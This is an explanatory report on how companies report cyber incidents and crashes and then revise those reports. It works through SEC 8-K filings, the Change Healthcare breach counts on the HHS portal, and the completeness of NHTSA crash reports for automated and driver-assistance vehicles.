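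River Financial Corporation, the parent of an Alabama bank, is a recent example of a company adding information in stages. Its shares are not listed on any exchange, but it still has to file with the SEC. It detected an intrusion on or about 19 June 2026 and filed four business days later. In the first report, River Financial Corporation's *Form 8-K* (2026), it disclosed that someone had deployed ransomware on part of its network and that some operations had suffered. It did not yet know whether the intruder had reached personal information, or whether a material impact was likely. Three updates followed:

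- On 6 July, River had reason to believe that certain data was "potentially impacted". It had no evidence that the incident had affected accounts.
- On 10 July, River confirmed that the intruder had removed data. It also disclosed two class-action lawsuits and wrote that it knew of no fraud resulting directly from the incident.
- On 30 July, River reported that it had obtained assurances from the attacker that the attacker had deleted the data.

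All three updates add information, and none clearly corrects an earlier statement. "Potentially impacted" became "removed" in four days, but the earlier wording was cautious enough to remain true. Five weeks after the first report, River still had not determined whether the data included personal information or whether a material impact was likely. Someone who judged the investigation's progress by the number of filings would have overestimated it.

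The updates also have to be read together. River mentioned the lawsuits on 10 July but not on 30 July, and its statement about accounts appears only in the 6 July filing. Each update begins with what has happened "since the date of the original filing", so leaving out an earlier statement doesn't mean that River withdrew it.

The copies on River's website are all headed Form 8-K, but *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide to Item 1.05, describes the three updates as 8-K/As. Readers can check the sequence on EDGAR, including which form type River used and whether it has filed anything since.

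### Two companies that the SEC's staff questioned

SEC staff can ask a company in writing to explain or expand a filing, and they later publish the letters and the replies. According to Debevoise, they sent 14 letters about Item 1.05 filings between late May and late July 2024. In most of them, the staff asked why a company had used Item 1.05 without determining that the incident was material, or asked about non-financial impacts.

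V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, received the first letter under the new rule, in January 2024. Its first report, reproduced in full on thrunt.pages.dev, contains more than the remark that it did not yet know the "full scope, nature and impact" of its incident. V.F. detected the attack on 13 December 2023 and filed three business days later. It reported that the attacker had encrypted some systems and stolen personal data, that V.F.'s shops were open, and that it was having trouble fulfilling online orders. It also said the incident had materially affected its operations, but it had not determined whether its finances would suffer.

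On 5 January the SEC's staff asked V.F. to describe the affected operations and known material impacts, and suggested that it also consider its relationships with vendors and the harm to its reputation from stolen data and unfulfilled orders. V.F.'s general counsel, Jennifer Sim, promised on 17 January to describe the operations and impacts, and V.F. filed its amendment the next day.

VF Corporation's *Form 8-K/A* covers the effects on operations well. Shops had not received new stock, customers had cancelled some orders, demand had dropped on some of the brands' websites, and some wholesale shipments had gone out late. VF had since caught up on delayed orders and substantially restored its systems. It believed it had removed the attacker on 15 December, before it filed the first report.

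V.F. also estimated in the amendment that the attacker had stolen personal data of about 35.5 million consumers, a figure the staff had not asked for. The company added that it did not keep these consumers' social security numbers, bank details or payment-card details.

V.F. reported less about the impact than the SEC's staff had suggested. It wrote that the material impacts were limited to the operational ones it had already disclosed, and that it did not expect a material effect on its finances. It did not discuss vendor relationships or reputation separately. The staff closed their review on 29 January without further comment.

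The letter's effect is hard to judge. V.F. already had a duty to amend once it had the missing information, and the staff assumed in their letter that it would. The letter probably contributed to the extra detail on operations, because that detail closely matches what the staff requested. V.F. might have disclosed the number of consumers even without the letter. It did not say when it arrived at that estimate, so readers can't tell whether it met the four-day deadline for amendments.

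In its filing of 12 July 2024 (reproduced on thrunt.pages.dev), AT&T disclosed that attackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its wireless customers. The records covered about six months of 2022 and one day in January 2023. AT&T said they contained phone numbers but not names or the content of calls and texts.

AT&T first heard of the theft on 19 April, twelve weeks before it filed. The filing was still on time because the US Department of Justice had twice determined that a delay in publication was warranted. AT&T described the stolen data far more precisely than V.F. had after three business days. The incidents were too different for this to prove that longer deadlines produce better reports, but AT&T's filing shows how much a first report can contain when the company has had time to investigate.

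AT&T stated that the incident had had no material impact on its operations and was not reasonably likely to have one on its finances. This puzzled the SEC's staff, who asked on 26 July whether the incident was material. They asked AT&T to describe every material impact if it was, including any on its reputation, competitiveness and customer relationships, and to explain why it had used Item 1.05 if it was not.

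In its reply, AT&T argued that an incident can be material without having a material impact, because "'material' is broader than 'material impact'" (quoted in Ervine, 2024, *Cyber Incidents*). On this view, materiality depends on what investors would want to know, and they might well want to know that someone has copied the call records of nearly every customer, even if the company loses nothing.

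AT&T had told the SEC's staff that the incident was important to investors mainly because of the risks to the company's reputation and to how customers saw it. In their closing letter of 19 August, the staff wrote that it "appears inconsistent" to rely on those risks and also report no material impact on reputation or customers' perceptions. But they asked for nothing further, and edgar.tools lists no amendment by AT&T.

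AT&T's distinction is a reasonable reading of the definition, but the staff had the better point about this filing. If investors needed to know about the incident because of the risk to AT&T's reputation, the filing should have mentioned that risk. AT&T gave its reasoning only in the correspondence, where few investors would look.

The exchange also shows that "no material impact" is hard to interpret in an Item 1.05 filing. The company may have found the incident immaterial and filed anyway, as many did in early 2024. It may think, like AT&T, that the incident matters to investors but won't harm the company much. Or it may mean only that it expects no financial harm. Few filings contain enough information to tell which of these the company means.

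The published AT&T letter is a better source to cite than Debevoise's review, which quotes the staff as asking about the types of data stolen and the length of the intrusion. The letter contains no such request, and AT&T had already given most of that information in its filing.

### The incidents reported elsewhere

The amendment rates for Item 1.05 leave out most of the cyber incidents that companies disclose on Form 8-K. In *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy*, Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label almost 293,000 filings from January 2022 to June 2026 by the events they describe, regardless of the heading the company chose. The model labelled 309 filings as reports of cyber incidents, and only 48 of those carried Item 1.05.

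The overall share of 16 percent (48 of 309) understates current use of Item 1.05, because companies could not use it before December 2023. Dolphin and colleagues found that about two thirds of filings since then have used other headings, mainly Item 8.01. That implies roughly 145 cyber filings since the rule took effect, about 100 of them outside Item 1.05.

These numbers are approximate. When a stronger model checked a sample of the labels across all types of event, it rated 73 percent correct, and the study gives no separate figure for cyber incidents. The study's count of 48 is also well below the 71 filings in the edgar.tools catalogue. It is close to the 49 that the catalogue does not mark as amendments, so the study may have left out most amendments.

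Other counts show the same pattern. Greenberg Traurig found that 26 of the 41 companies that disclosed a new incident between April 2024 and February 2025 used Item 8.01. compliancehub.wiki (2026) reports more recent figures from Debevoise's tracker, which show 29 companies filing under Item 1.05, 50 under Item 8.01 and five under both. The article says these figures start in December 2023, but that can't be right, because Debevoise had already counted 26 Item 1.05 filers by February 2025 and more than 20 others had joined them by May 2026. The figures fit the two years after the staff's statement much better, since edgar.tools shows 30 companies starting to use Item 1.05 in that time.

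Companies use Item 8.01 instead of Item 1.05 for incidents they consider minor and for those they have not assessed yet. First reports on the unassessed incidents are probably the least complete, so a study restricted to Item 1.05 may find that first reports have improved when companies have only moved the incomplete ones to Item 8.01. Greenberg Traurig found that Item 8.01 filings were considerably shorter, usually just a general overview, because the content requirements of Item 1.05 do not apply to them.

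A reader can learn very little from the absence of a follow-up under Item 8.01, because the company may have found nothing material or may still be investigating. It must still decide whether the incident is material, as Gerding reminded companies, but it need not announce a finding that it is not. Some companies state their view at the start. Upbound Group reported incidents in 2026 as "not material" on current facts and promised to reassess, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*.

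To follow an incident from start to finish, a reader has to search by company, across all headings and both original 8-Ks and amendments. The medical-device maker Stryker disclosed an attack under Item 8.01 on 11 March 2026, before it knew whether the impact would be material. The next day it described the disruption under Item 7.01, a heading for information that companies want to give all investors at the same time. edgar.tools also lists an Item 1.05 filing dated 9 April, although the vendor's guide states that none followed. That filing is marked as an amendment, so a search limited to original 8-Ks would miss it.

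## Checking early figures for people affected and early claims about the attacker

Companies rarely have to correct their first cyber filings, partly because they make so few definite claims in them. They do sometimes say who attacked them and how many people the attack affected. Both claims changed after the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, and the dated filings show when.

Change is a subsidiary of the US health insurer UnitedHealth Group. It passes claims and payments between healthcare providers and insurers, and handles about half of all US medical claims, according to The Record's *Change Healthcare says 100 million people impacted by February ransomware attack*. On 21 February 2024, attackers encrypted its systems, having already copied a large amount of patient data.

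### Who attacked Change Healthcare

UnitedHealth reported the attack under Item 1.05 the next day. In its first Form 8-K (2024), the company attributed the intrusion to a "suspected nation-state associated cyber security threat actor" and gave no reason for the suspicion.

On 8 March the company amended the filing and attributed the intrusion to "cybercrime threat actors". The body of the amendment, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-02-22 UNITEDHEALTH GROUP INC Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), names no group. UnitedHealth had already blamed the ransomware group Blackcat in February, according to a CNBC report cited in a letter from House Oversight Committee Democrats (2024). Anyone who relied on the SEC filings alone therefore had an outdated attribution for at least a week.

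UnitedHealth never wrote that its first attribution was wrong. It called the new one "an update", and it had described the first attacker only as "suspected". This is a borderline case under the previous section's test for a correction. The change still mattered to patients, because criminals are more likely than spies to sell or publish stolen records.

An early attribution of the Change Healthcare attack could name the BlackCat group, its affiliate or a second group, RansomHub, and be partly right. Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, testified that the attacker was a criminal "calling themselves ALPHV or BlackCat", as quoted by a senator in *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Nebraska AG's Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Survives Motion to Dismiss*, an affiliate of BlackCat carried out the attack. BlackCat kept the ransom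 and shut down, and the affiliate took a copy of the data to RansomHub.

UnitedHealth is almost certainly the unnamed company in the Debevoise review that first suspected a nation-state and later blamed a cybercrime group. Three of the 26 companies in that review first suspected a nation-state, and the other two named the Russian-linked group Midnight Blizzard. Three cases, one of them revised, are too few to show how reliable such claims are. Only six of the 26 companies identified an attacker by name or type, so most made no claim about the attacker that could prove wrong.

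One claim in UnitedHealth's first filing is still in dispute. The company wrote that it believed the disruption was specific to Change's systems, and it repeated this in March. In a letter of 14 May, Senator Bill Cassidy (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate's health committee, called the claim false. Two weeks earlier, in *Testimony of Andrew Witty*, Witty (2024) had told another Senate committee that there was no evidence the attack had spread beyond Change. The SEC filings don't contain enough detail to settle the dispute.

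### From 500 people to 192.7 million

In its first two SEC filings, UnitedHealth did not give the number of people affected. Later figures appeared in several places and did not all count the same thing.

| Date | Where it appeared | Attacker or number of people | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2024 | Form 8-K | Suspected nation-state actor; no number | A suspicion, one day after detection |
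| 8 March 2024 | First 8-K/A | Cybercrime actors; no number | Investigation still under way |
| 24 April 2024 | Second 8-K/A | "A substantial proportion of people in America" | A sample of the files |
| 19 July 2024 | Breach report to the US health department | 500 | Placeholder figure |
| 22 October 2024 | Update to the health department | About 100 million | Notices sent so far |
| 24 January 2025 | Public statement | About 190 million | Estimate of people affected |
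| 31 July 2025 | Letter to state attorneys general | 192.7 million | Final estimate, including some duplicates |

The vague statement of April 2024 was the best of the early ones. It gave no figure, but it correctly warned most Americans that their data might be in the files. A more precise estimate in September 2024 was too low. *A Note About 500 Breach "Markers"* (Vanwyk, 2024), a post for the compliance software company Bluesight, still put the number at about a third of the US population, while the final figure is more than half.

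The figure of 500 comes from the public breach portal of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), where Change filed its report 149 days after detecting the attack. That was far longer than any deadline described earlier in this report allows, but Change still could not give a realistic number. HHS explained in its *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* that 500 was the minimum for a public listing and that Change was still working out the total.

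In October, Change told HHS that it had sent about 100 million notices. The portal showed the new number from 24 October, according to SC Media's *Change Healthcare breach affected 100 million Americans*. In January 2025 the company raised its estimate to 190 million. A spokesperson said the company would confirm and file the final number with HHS later, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare ups data breach estimate to 190 million people*. It did so that summer, and by mid-August the portal showed 192.7 million, according to Reuters' *Hack at UnitedHealth's tech unit impacted 192.7 million people* (2025).

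HHS overwrites the old number and keeps the original date, so someone who looks up the case on the portal today can't see this history. A saved copy of HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Breach Portal* from late October 2024 shows 100,000,000 people beside the submission date 07/19/2024. A reader would reasonably conclude that Change had reported 100 million people in July, but it had reported 500.

At least one news site seems to have made this kind of mistake. *Change Healthcare data breach exposed personal information of over 192 million people*, published by teiss, dates the figure of 190 million to 19 July 2024, six months before the company announced it. A reader could also make the opposite mistake and date an early figure too late, because the HHS question-and-answer page, last updated in March 2025, still gives the figure of 500 in its third answer, although its eleventh includes the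 100 million notices.

SEC filings and NHTSA crash reports are easier to check than entries on the HHS portal, because each amendment or new version leaves the earlier one in place. To check what the portal showed earlier, a reader needs an archived copy or a news report from the time.

### Where 500 and 501 come from

Under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, an organisation must tell HHS about a breach affecting 500 or more people within 60 days of discovering it, and HHS must list the breach publicly. For smaller breaches, the organisation can wait until 60 days after the end of the year.

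Suppose a hospital discovers on 1 March that an intruder has been in its patient database. By late April it is sure that the intruder reached the records of more than 500 patients, but it has not finished reviewing the files. The HHS form has a field for the approximate number of people affected, and under the instructions, filers who are uncertain should give an estimate and send an addendum later. The hospital enters 500, meaning "at least 500". Some organisations enter 501, perhaps because a separate duty to inform the media applies only above 500 residents of a state.

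The hospital has met its deadline, and HHS knows that a large breach has occurred. But the portal lists the 500 in the same column as real counts and doesn't mark it as provisional. The European draft form described earlier would let the hospital answer "number to be determined" instead.

HHS checks reports with the organisation before it posts them, usually within 14 days. These checks evidently don't remove placeholders, since HHS posted Change's figure of 500 people affected while knowing the company was still counting.

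Placeholder figures are common. Vanwyk found that 49 of the 488 reports on the portal for 2024, as of 12 September, gave one. The HIPAA Journal counted six such reports in December 2025, three in January 2026 and seven in February.

Several signs help to tell a placeholder from a true count of 500:

- The incident is a hack or ransomware attack, and the organisation has far more than 500 patients.
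- The organisation filed close to 60 days after discovering the breach.
- Its public notice mentions a continuing review of the files.
- It has given a state attorney general a larger number.

None of these is conclusive. One of the 49 reports from 2024 concerned improperly stored paper records, for which 500 may well have been a fair estimate. Figures given to states can't simply replace the 500, because, as Vanwyk points out, most states don't separate patients from other people. A state total may therefore include employees or customers whom HHS would not count.

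Many placeholders stay on the portal for a long time. DataBreaches.net's *ENFORCEMENT How does HHS follow up on reports that 500 were affected* (2024) identified 57 apparent placeholders from 2023. Organisations had updated only four of them by the end of that year. Vanwyk followed the other 53 and found 38 unchanged in September 2024. Organisations had updated 19 of the 57, or one third, after 8 to 20 months.

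At least within the first year or so, the 2023 counts don't support the HIPAA Journal's statement that organisations "usually, but not always" update these figures. Some of the 38 entries may have been correct all along, but it is hard to believe that most were. Another 36 entries from 2019 to 2022 still showed 500, and at least nine of those were for ransomware attacks.

HHS seems to do little about placeholder counts. DataBreaches.net read the department's closing statements on early cases with a count of 500 and found none in which HHS had questioned the number. The site also asked HHS how it follows up on placeholders and then filed a freedom-of-information request, but had received no substantive answer to either.

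### A count that rose and a count that fell

Healthcare Interactive, an insurance-enrolment platform, did the same as Change on a smaller scale. According to Patient Protect, which publishes a newsletter on health-data breaches, the company reported 501 people to HHS on 22 September 2025. On 7 January 2026 it told the Oregon attorney general that the number was 3,056,950. The first figure was a placeholder rather than a failed estimate, so the second was the first real count, given three and a half months after the first report. Because the company gave that count to a state official, someone watching only the federal portal could have missed it.

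Counts can also fall. The insurer Aflac first estimated that a 2025 breach had affected 22 million people, and the later figure was 13 million, according to Briefly's *Top 20 Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025*, a short news summary. This is weaker evidence than the Change filings because the summary doesn't explain what either figure covers. Aflac may have overcounted at first. Both figures could also be correct if the 22 million includes everyone whose data the intruder could have reached and the 13 million includes only those whose health information HIPAA protects.

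A reader who sees a large drop should compare the definitions in the two original filings before concluding that the first figure was wrong.

### Why counts move

The simplest reason is that nobody has read all the files yet. UnitedHealth based its April 2024 statement on a sample. Witty told the Senate in written answers that the company was working on a dataset obtained through the FBI and had to unpack many layers of compressed files to find out whose data they contained. The company did not describe the review as substantially complete until January 2025, almost eleven months after the attack.

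Duplicate records, by contrast, inflate the count. If one clinic lists a patient as Catherine Jones and another lists her as Cathy Jones, a computer may count her twice. *Change Healthcare data breach victim count rises to 193 million* (McKeon, 2025) reports that Change tried to remove such duplicates but told the attorneys general that "complete deduplication was not feasible" because of differences in spelling. The final figure of 192.7 million may therefore be somewhat too high, although the earlier figures were all too low.

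It can also be unclear which organisation the data belongs to. Change held records for thousands of providers and insurers, each of which could notify its own patients or leave that to Change. HHS decided that the 60-day notification period for these organisations would start only when they had the information they needed from Change or UnitedHealth. About 1.3 million of the 192.7 million people affected were linked only to organisations that handled their own notifications. If those organisations also filed on the HHS portal, adding up the portal's entries would count their patients twice.

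Sometimes Change could not tell which organisation a record had come from. In New Hampshire, it notified 188,183 of the 655,282 affected residents on behalf of an "Unidentified Covered Entity". The HIPAA Journal scales this up to about 55 million people nationwide. That estimate assumes every state resembles New Hampshire, so the actual number could be quite different, though the problem was clearly not small.

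The last reason is that what is being counted changes, which explains much of the confusion about Change Healthcare. HHS reported in October 2024 that the company had sent "approximately 100 million individual notices". The portal then listed the same number under individuals affected, and news reports described it as the number of people affected. McKeon later called it UnitedHealth's initial estimate.

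The company was still sending letters in October, so the 100 million figure counts only the notices sent by then, whereas 190 million is an estimate of everyone affected. Some of the difference may be people the company had only just identified, but the published figures don't show how many. The two later figures are easier to compare because both are estimates of the number of people affected, and they differ by only 1.4 percent.

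The number of letters mailed is an imperfect measure of the number of people affected. It leaves out people whose addresses are missing and may count someone twice if their name appears under two spellings. The health-records company Cerner (2026) disclosed that it counted this way. It told New Hampshire officials that it had notified 60,247 individuals there "as measured by the number of letters" it had mailed for customers that had delegated notification to it. That number leaves out anyone whose provider sent its own letters.

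Counts of accounts or records can also differ from the number of people affected. Suppose the invented taxi company finds that the stolen file lists 140,000 accounts and 3 million trips. Some customers have both a work account and a private one, so the file covers only 125,000 people. The company could truthfully report 3 million trip records, 140,000 accounts or 125,000 people. If it reported the first figure in June and the last in August, the breach would seem to have shrunk by 96 percent, although the stolen data was the same.

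SC Media described the Change breach as smaller than two others, comparing 100 million Americans with 3 billion Yahoo accounts and 2.9 billion records from a company called National Public Data. People, accounts and records are different units, so the comparison doesn't show which breach affected the most people.

### How far first counts usually miss

The Change, Healthcare Interactive and Aflac cases can't show how often first counts are wrong, or by how much, because they are well known for how far their numbers moved. Counts that stay the same don't make the news. The placeholder counts from 2023 come closer to a rate, but they measure how often organisations replace a placeholder, not how accurate genuine first estimates are.

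Averages are also a poor guide to the number of people affected. DataBreaches.net multiplied its 53 remaining placeholders by the mean breach size to estimate that almost ten million people were uncounted. The true number could be much lower, because a few enormous breaches pull that mean far above the typical size. It could also be much higher if one of the 53 breaches was enormous.

One uncorrected placeholder can greatly distort an annual total. According to HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, large breaches in 2024 affected about 243 million people, about 192 million of them in the largest breach. If Change had never replaced its placeholder of 500, the total would have been about 51 million.

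In a proper study, researchers would save the portal's data every month, exclude placeholders, and compare each remaining first figure with the figure two years later. They should report the median change, so that one very large breach could not skew the result, and report increases and decreases separately. They would also have to identify filings about the same breach, because organisations often report a breach to several agencies. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) found 8,019 filings for 4,080 breaches.

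## Reading a US crash report on an automated vehicle

NHTSA's crash reports would suit such a study better than the HHS portal because the agency publishes the successive versions of each report, companies answer most questions by choosing from a list, and anyone can download the files. The hard part is telling whether a missing answer is one the company didn't know or one it asked NHTSA not to publish.

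### What companies fill in

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), the dictionary for the data files, defines 137 fields. Many overlap, and *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) condensed them into 36 columns. The dictionary describes the form companies used until June 2025, when NHTSA shortened the form but kept the main questions.

The source of notice is a good place to start reading because it largely determines what else the company could know. A company may first learn of a crash through a complaint or legal claim, data the vehicle transmits (telematics), the police, its own staff, testing or the media.

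The company reports the system engaged as ADS, ADAS or "Unknown, see Narrative". It must name the highest level of automation engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash was over, so the answer doesn't show that the system was driving at impact. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, separated crashes in which the ADS was engaged at impact from those in which it was not, using 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles with an ADS. The system was not engaged at impact in 39 percent of the 2021 crashes, usually because a safety driver had deliberately taken over. The figure was 4 percent in the first half of 2025 because few of the vehicles still had a safety driver.

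The company enters the severity of the worst injury that anyone has confirmed or alleged, on a scale from "No Injuries Reported" to "Fatality", or enters "Unknown". Someone may still have been hurt in a crash marked "No Injuries Reported". For example, a passenger whose neck starts to ache the next morning may not have called the company yet.

For damage, the company marks the point of contact on each vehicle and enters whether air bags deployed and whether a vehicle was towed. None of these answers shows how bad the damage was, and tows are especially misleading for driverless fleets. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the ADS files up to August 2026. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Jang attributes this to fleet operators collecting any vehicle that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

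The company selects the vehicle's pre-crash movement from a list of options such as "Stopped" or "Making Left Turn". Under data availability, it ticks which kinds of evidence exist, such as video, telematics or a police report, but does not give their contents. This field is useful when another answer is missing. For example, if the severity is "Unknown" but the company has ticked the box for a police report, someone could probably find the severity in that report.

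The narrative is the company's own account of the crash, and readers should not rely on it alone. Jang had a language model read the narratives of ADS crashes and judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. It often answered no because the narrative omitted something that the company had entered elsewhere on the form:

- an injury, in 18 of 241 crashes with one
- an air bag deployment, in 20 of 112
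- the involvement of the police, in 237 of 512

These are minimum figures. If a narrative omitted an injury but mentioned an air bag, the model would still have returned "yes", and the omission would not have been counted.

The narratives also tend to understate the automated vehicle's part in a crash. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the ADS vehicle had struck the other one, but the model, given only the narratives, identified the ADS vehicle as the striking one in just seven. Jang blames the operators' wording, though model error may explain some of the disagreement.

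Even a completed field can mislead, because companies interpret the choices differently. For a car with nobody inside to take over, Waymo enters "None" as the operator type, while Cruise entered "Remote". Jang found that selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, so a researcher who used this filter to study driverless cars in general would get almost only Waymo's crashes.

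### A taxi fleet and a privately owned car

The invented taxi company has to report its Phoenix crash by Saturday 6 June, five days after the taxi hit the parked van. Suppose that in the same week a carmaker gets a letter from a lawyer whose client hit a parked van last summer while using the Level 2 system in one of the company's cars. The car transmits no data, so the carmaker first learns of the crash from the letter.

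| Field | Taxi company | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Telematics | Complaint or claim |
| System engaged | ADS | ADAS, because the client alleges it |
| Highest severity alleged | Unknown | Serious, because the client alleges a stay in hospital |
| Damage | Front; air bags deployed | Front; air bags unknown |
| Pre-crash movement | Proceeding straight | Unknown |
| Data availability | Telematics, video | Complaint |
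| Narrative | Speed and position up to the impact | The client's account |

The taxi company knows much more about the crash but less about the injury. NHTSA's 2022 reports confirm that how a company learns of a crash matters. Companies learned of Level 2 crashes mostly from telematics and from complaints or claims, while for ADS crashes, field reports from employees were also a major source.

That difference probably explains why fleets report injuries more completely. A taxi company can call its passenger and send someone to the scene. A carmaker that gets an automatic alert from a private car may know within minutes that the air bags deployed, but never learn whether the driver was hurt.

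Such gaps can remain because NHTSA does not require a company to look for missing facts. The taxi company has to update its report because it learns on 9 June that the passenger went to hospital. If nobody had told it, the severity could have stayed "Unknown" permanently.

Some Level 2 crashes never enter the files. If the lawyer's letter had not mentioned the driver-assistance system, the carmaker would probably have had no reason to report the crash. The files therefore omit some of the crashes that companies know least about.

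### Matching reports of the same crash

All versions of a report share one ID, and NHTSA requires each update to repeat all the information instead of referring to an earlier version. Readers can therefore compare two versions field by field, which is much easier than piecing together a series of 8-K filings like River Financial's.

However, some corrections may not be visible in the public file. A company that discovers an error in its report should mention the correction in an update, but it can also ask NHTSA to replace the report. The order doesn't specify whether the original would stay in the file.

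A separate number, the Same Incident ID, links reports that different companies file on the same crash. NHTSA generates it from the information in the reports. If a company enters the wrong vehicle identification number or leaves it out, the link may be missing or wrong. The ID may also differ between two versions of the same report.

NHTSA's links between reports of the same crash work well in the ADS files. Jang identified 2,668 separate crashes and found only five pairs of reports that NHTSA had failed to link. The links may be less reliable in the Level 2 files, because a carmaker working from a complaint is more likely to have the wrong vehicle number or none.

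Anyone counting crashes has to use both identifiers. Jang started with 3,773 filings and kept only the latest version of each report, which left 3,336. Jang then removed 305 reports because the crash was in a parking lot or the company had not confirmed that the ADS was engaged. The remaining 3,031 reports described 2,668 crashes, so about one report in eight covered a crash already in the file.

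The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, had trouble with these duplicates. In a comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) argued that researchers should be able to download the latest file, run a program and get usable results. It wrote that this is currently impossible because the file contains many duplicate records, "often containing different information", and many very minor incidents.

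For its own study of driverless vehicles, IIHS excluded 25 percent of the unique records because the incident had not happened on a public road, a person had been driving, or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78 percent of the rest because the crashes were less serious than those people usually report to the police. This left about 17 of every 100 unique records.

The 25 percent of reports excluded mostly reflects the different purposes of NHTSA and IIHS. It is not an error rate and has nothing to do with blank fields. A company that reports a bump before anyone has watched the video has done what NHTSA wants, even if the bump turns out to have been a pothole. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that the reports are valuable for spotting incidents but can't support safety comparisons without further work.

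Duplicates should be rarer in the newer files because, since June 2025, only one company has had to report a crash unless another has materially different information. The remaining duplicates are therefore more likely to conflict. Suppose the taxi company enters "No Injuries Reported", while the developer of the taxi's software enters "Minor" because the passenger emailed it about a sore neck. Both companies have reported honestly, but a reader who kept only one report might lose the injury, so it is better to keep both answers and note the conflict.

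IIHS asked NHTSA to mark a primary record for each crash or to publish a single, up-to-date record. NHTSA replied to such requests in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It wrote that research is not the main purpose of the order, but that it would consider ways to make the data easier to use.

### How serious were the early Level 2 crashes?

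Missing answers had a large effect on the first figures NHTSA published. By 15 May 2022, companies had reported 392 crashes of vehicles with Level 2 ADAS. According to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), they had given injury severity for only 98 of these, a quarter. Six of the 98 crashes were fatal and five caused serious injuries.

Eleven is 11.2 percent of the 98 crashes whose severity is known. The share among all 392 depends on the severity of the other 294, which is unknown.

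| Assumption about the 294 unknown crashes | Serious or fatal crashes | Share of all 392 |
|---|---|---|
| None was serious or fatal | 11 | 2.8% |
| The same share as among the 98 | 44 | 11.2% |
| All were serious or fatal | 305 | 77.8% |

Because 75 percent of the answers were missing, the true share could have been anywhere from 2.8 to 77.8 percent. The same method works for any field with unknown answers. Counting them all as "no" gives the lowest possible share, and counting them all as "yes" gives the highest.

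Neither extreme is likely. Police, lawyers and reporters take more interest in serious injuries than in minor ones, so companies probably heard about the worst crashes more often, and the true share was probably below 11.2 percent. But every crash had met a reporting threshold, such as an air bag deployment or a tow, so at least some of the 294 probably caused serious injuries that the companies never heard about, though we can't tell from the files how many.

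NHTSA used the latest version of each report, so these gaps remained after any updates. Some of the crashes had happened ten months earlier. The share of unknown answers in the first versions was probably at least as high.

NHTSA knew of one more fatal crash but left it out of the chart. The agency counted a crash as Level 2 only if the company had answered "No" when asked whether the vehicle had an ADS, and for this crash the field was blank. Including it would barely change the range, which would become 3.1 to 77.9 percent, but would raise the number of fatal crashes from six to seven.

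This can still happen because NHTSA's current charts leave out crashes where the company doesn't know which system was engaged. The agency puts those reports in a separate file called "Other", so anyone looking for fatal crashes needs to search that file too. Companies must now complete every field on the online form, so a missing fact should at least appear as "Unknown".

NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) on ADS crashes, from the same month, is very different. Of 130 crashes, 108 had no reported injuries and one had serious injuries, so companies had given a severity for at least about 84 percent. The figure is approximate because NHTSA may have counted a crash twice if two companies disagreed about it.

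In 2022, companies had to report an ADS crash even if it just scratched a bumper, but a Level 2 crash only if it was more serious, so the two reports don't show that ADS crashes are milder. They do show that ADS operators knew much more about injuries than the makers of Level 2 cars did.

### Unknown answers in the newer files

More recent studies suggest that ADS reports have few gaps in some fields. Jang could tell whether anyone was on board in 99.8 percent of 2,450 ADS crashes by using the seat-belt field, which has an option for an empty vehicle. Wiacek's team used the narratives and the other fields to identify the type of crash in all but three of 1,437 cases.

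Injury severity also seems fairly complete for ADS crashes. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) removed records with invalid injury labels, presumably including "Unknown", and records that lacked other data its model needed. It still had 1,477 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, while Wiacek counted 1,493 for the same period. The studies may have merged duplicates differently, but their totals would probably differ more if many severities were unknown.

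Reports are less complete on pre-crash movement. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of ADS crashes than of human drivers' crashes. As a check, Jang counted every ADS crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn, which should overstate the ADS share. The ADS share was still below the human share in all ten main comparisons. When Jang also added crashes whose movement was listed as "Other, see Narrative" or unknown, the ADS share exceeded the human share in nine of the ten. As with the 2022 severity figures, there were enough missing answers to change the conclusion.

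Neither these studies nor NHTSA's 2026 estimates give the share of unknown answers for each company, but it can be calculated from the public files. The first version of each report shows what the company did not know when it filed, and the latest version shows what it still had not filled in. The count should include the "Other" file and keep redacted answers separate. Reports from before June 2025 should also be counted separately because the form changed.

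For Level 2 crashes, an average across companies would mostly reflect Tesla's reports. Tesla files roughly 85 percent of the total, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation by a news site that covers electric vehicles. For example, if Tesla left the severity unknown in 20 percent of its reports and every other company did so in 80 percent, the overall figure would be 29 percent, close to Tesla's rate but far from every other company's.

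### What the update rates leave out

NHTSA expects companies to update relatively few of their reports. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), part of its request to continue collecting the reports, contains these annual estimates:

| | Five-day reports | Updates | Update rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 ADAS | 3,704 | 333 | 9% |
| ADS | 2,810 | 112 | 4% |

NHTSA made these forecasts to estimate how much time companies would spend on paperwork, not to measure the quality of the reports. A low rate of updates may mean that the first reports were detailed, but it could also mean that companies learned nothing more after filing them.

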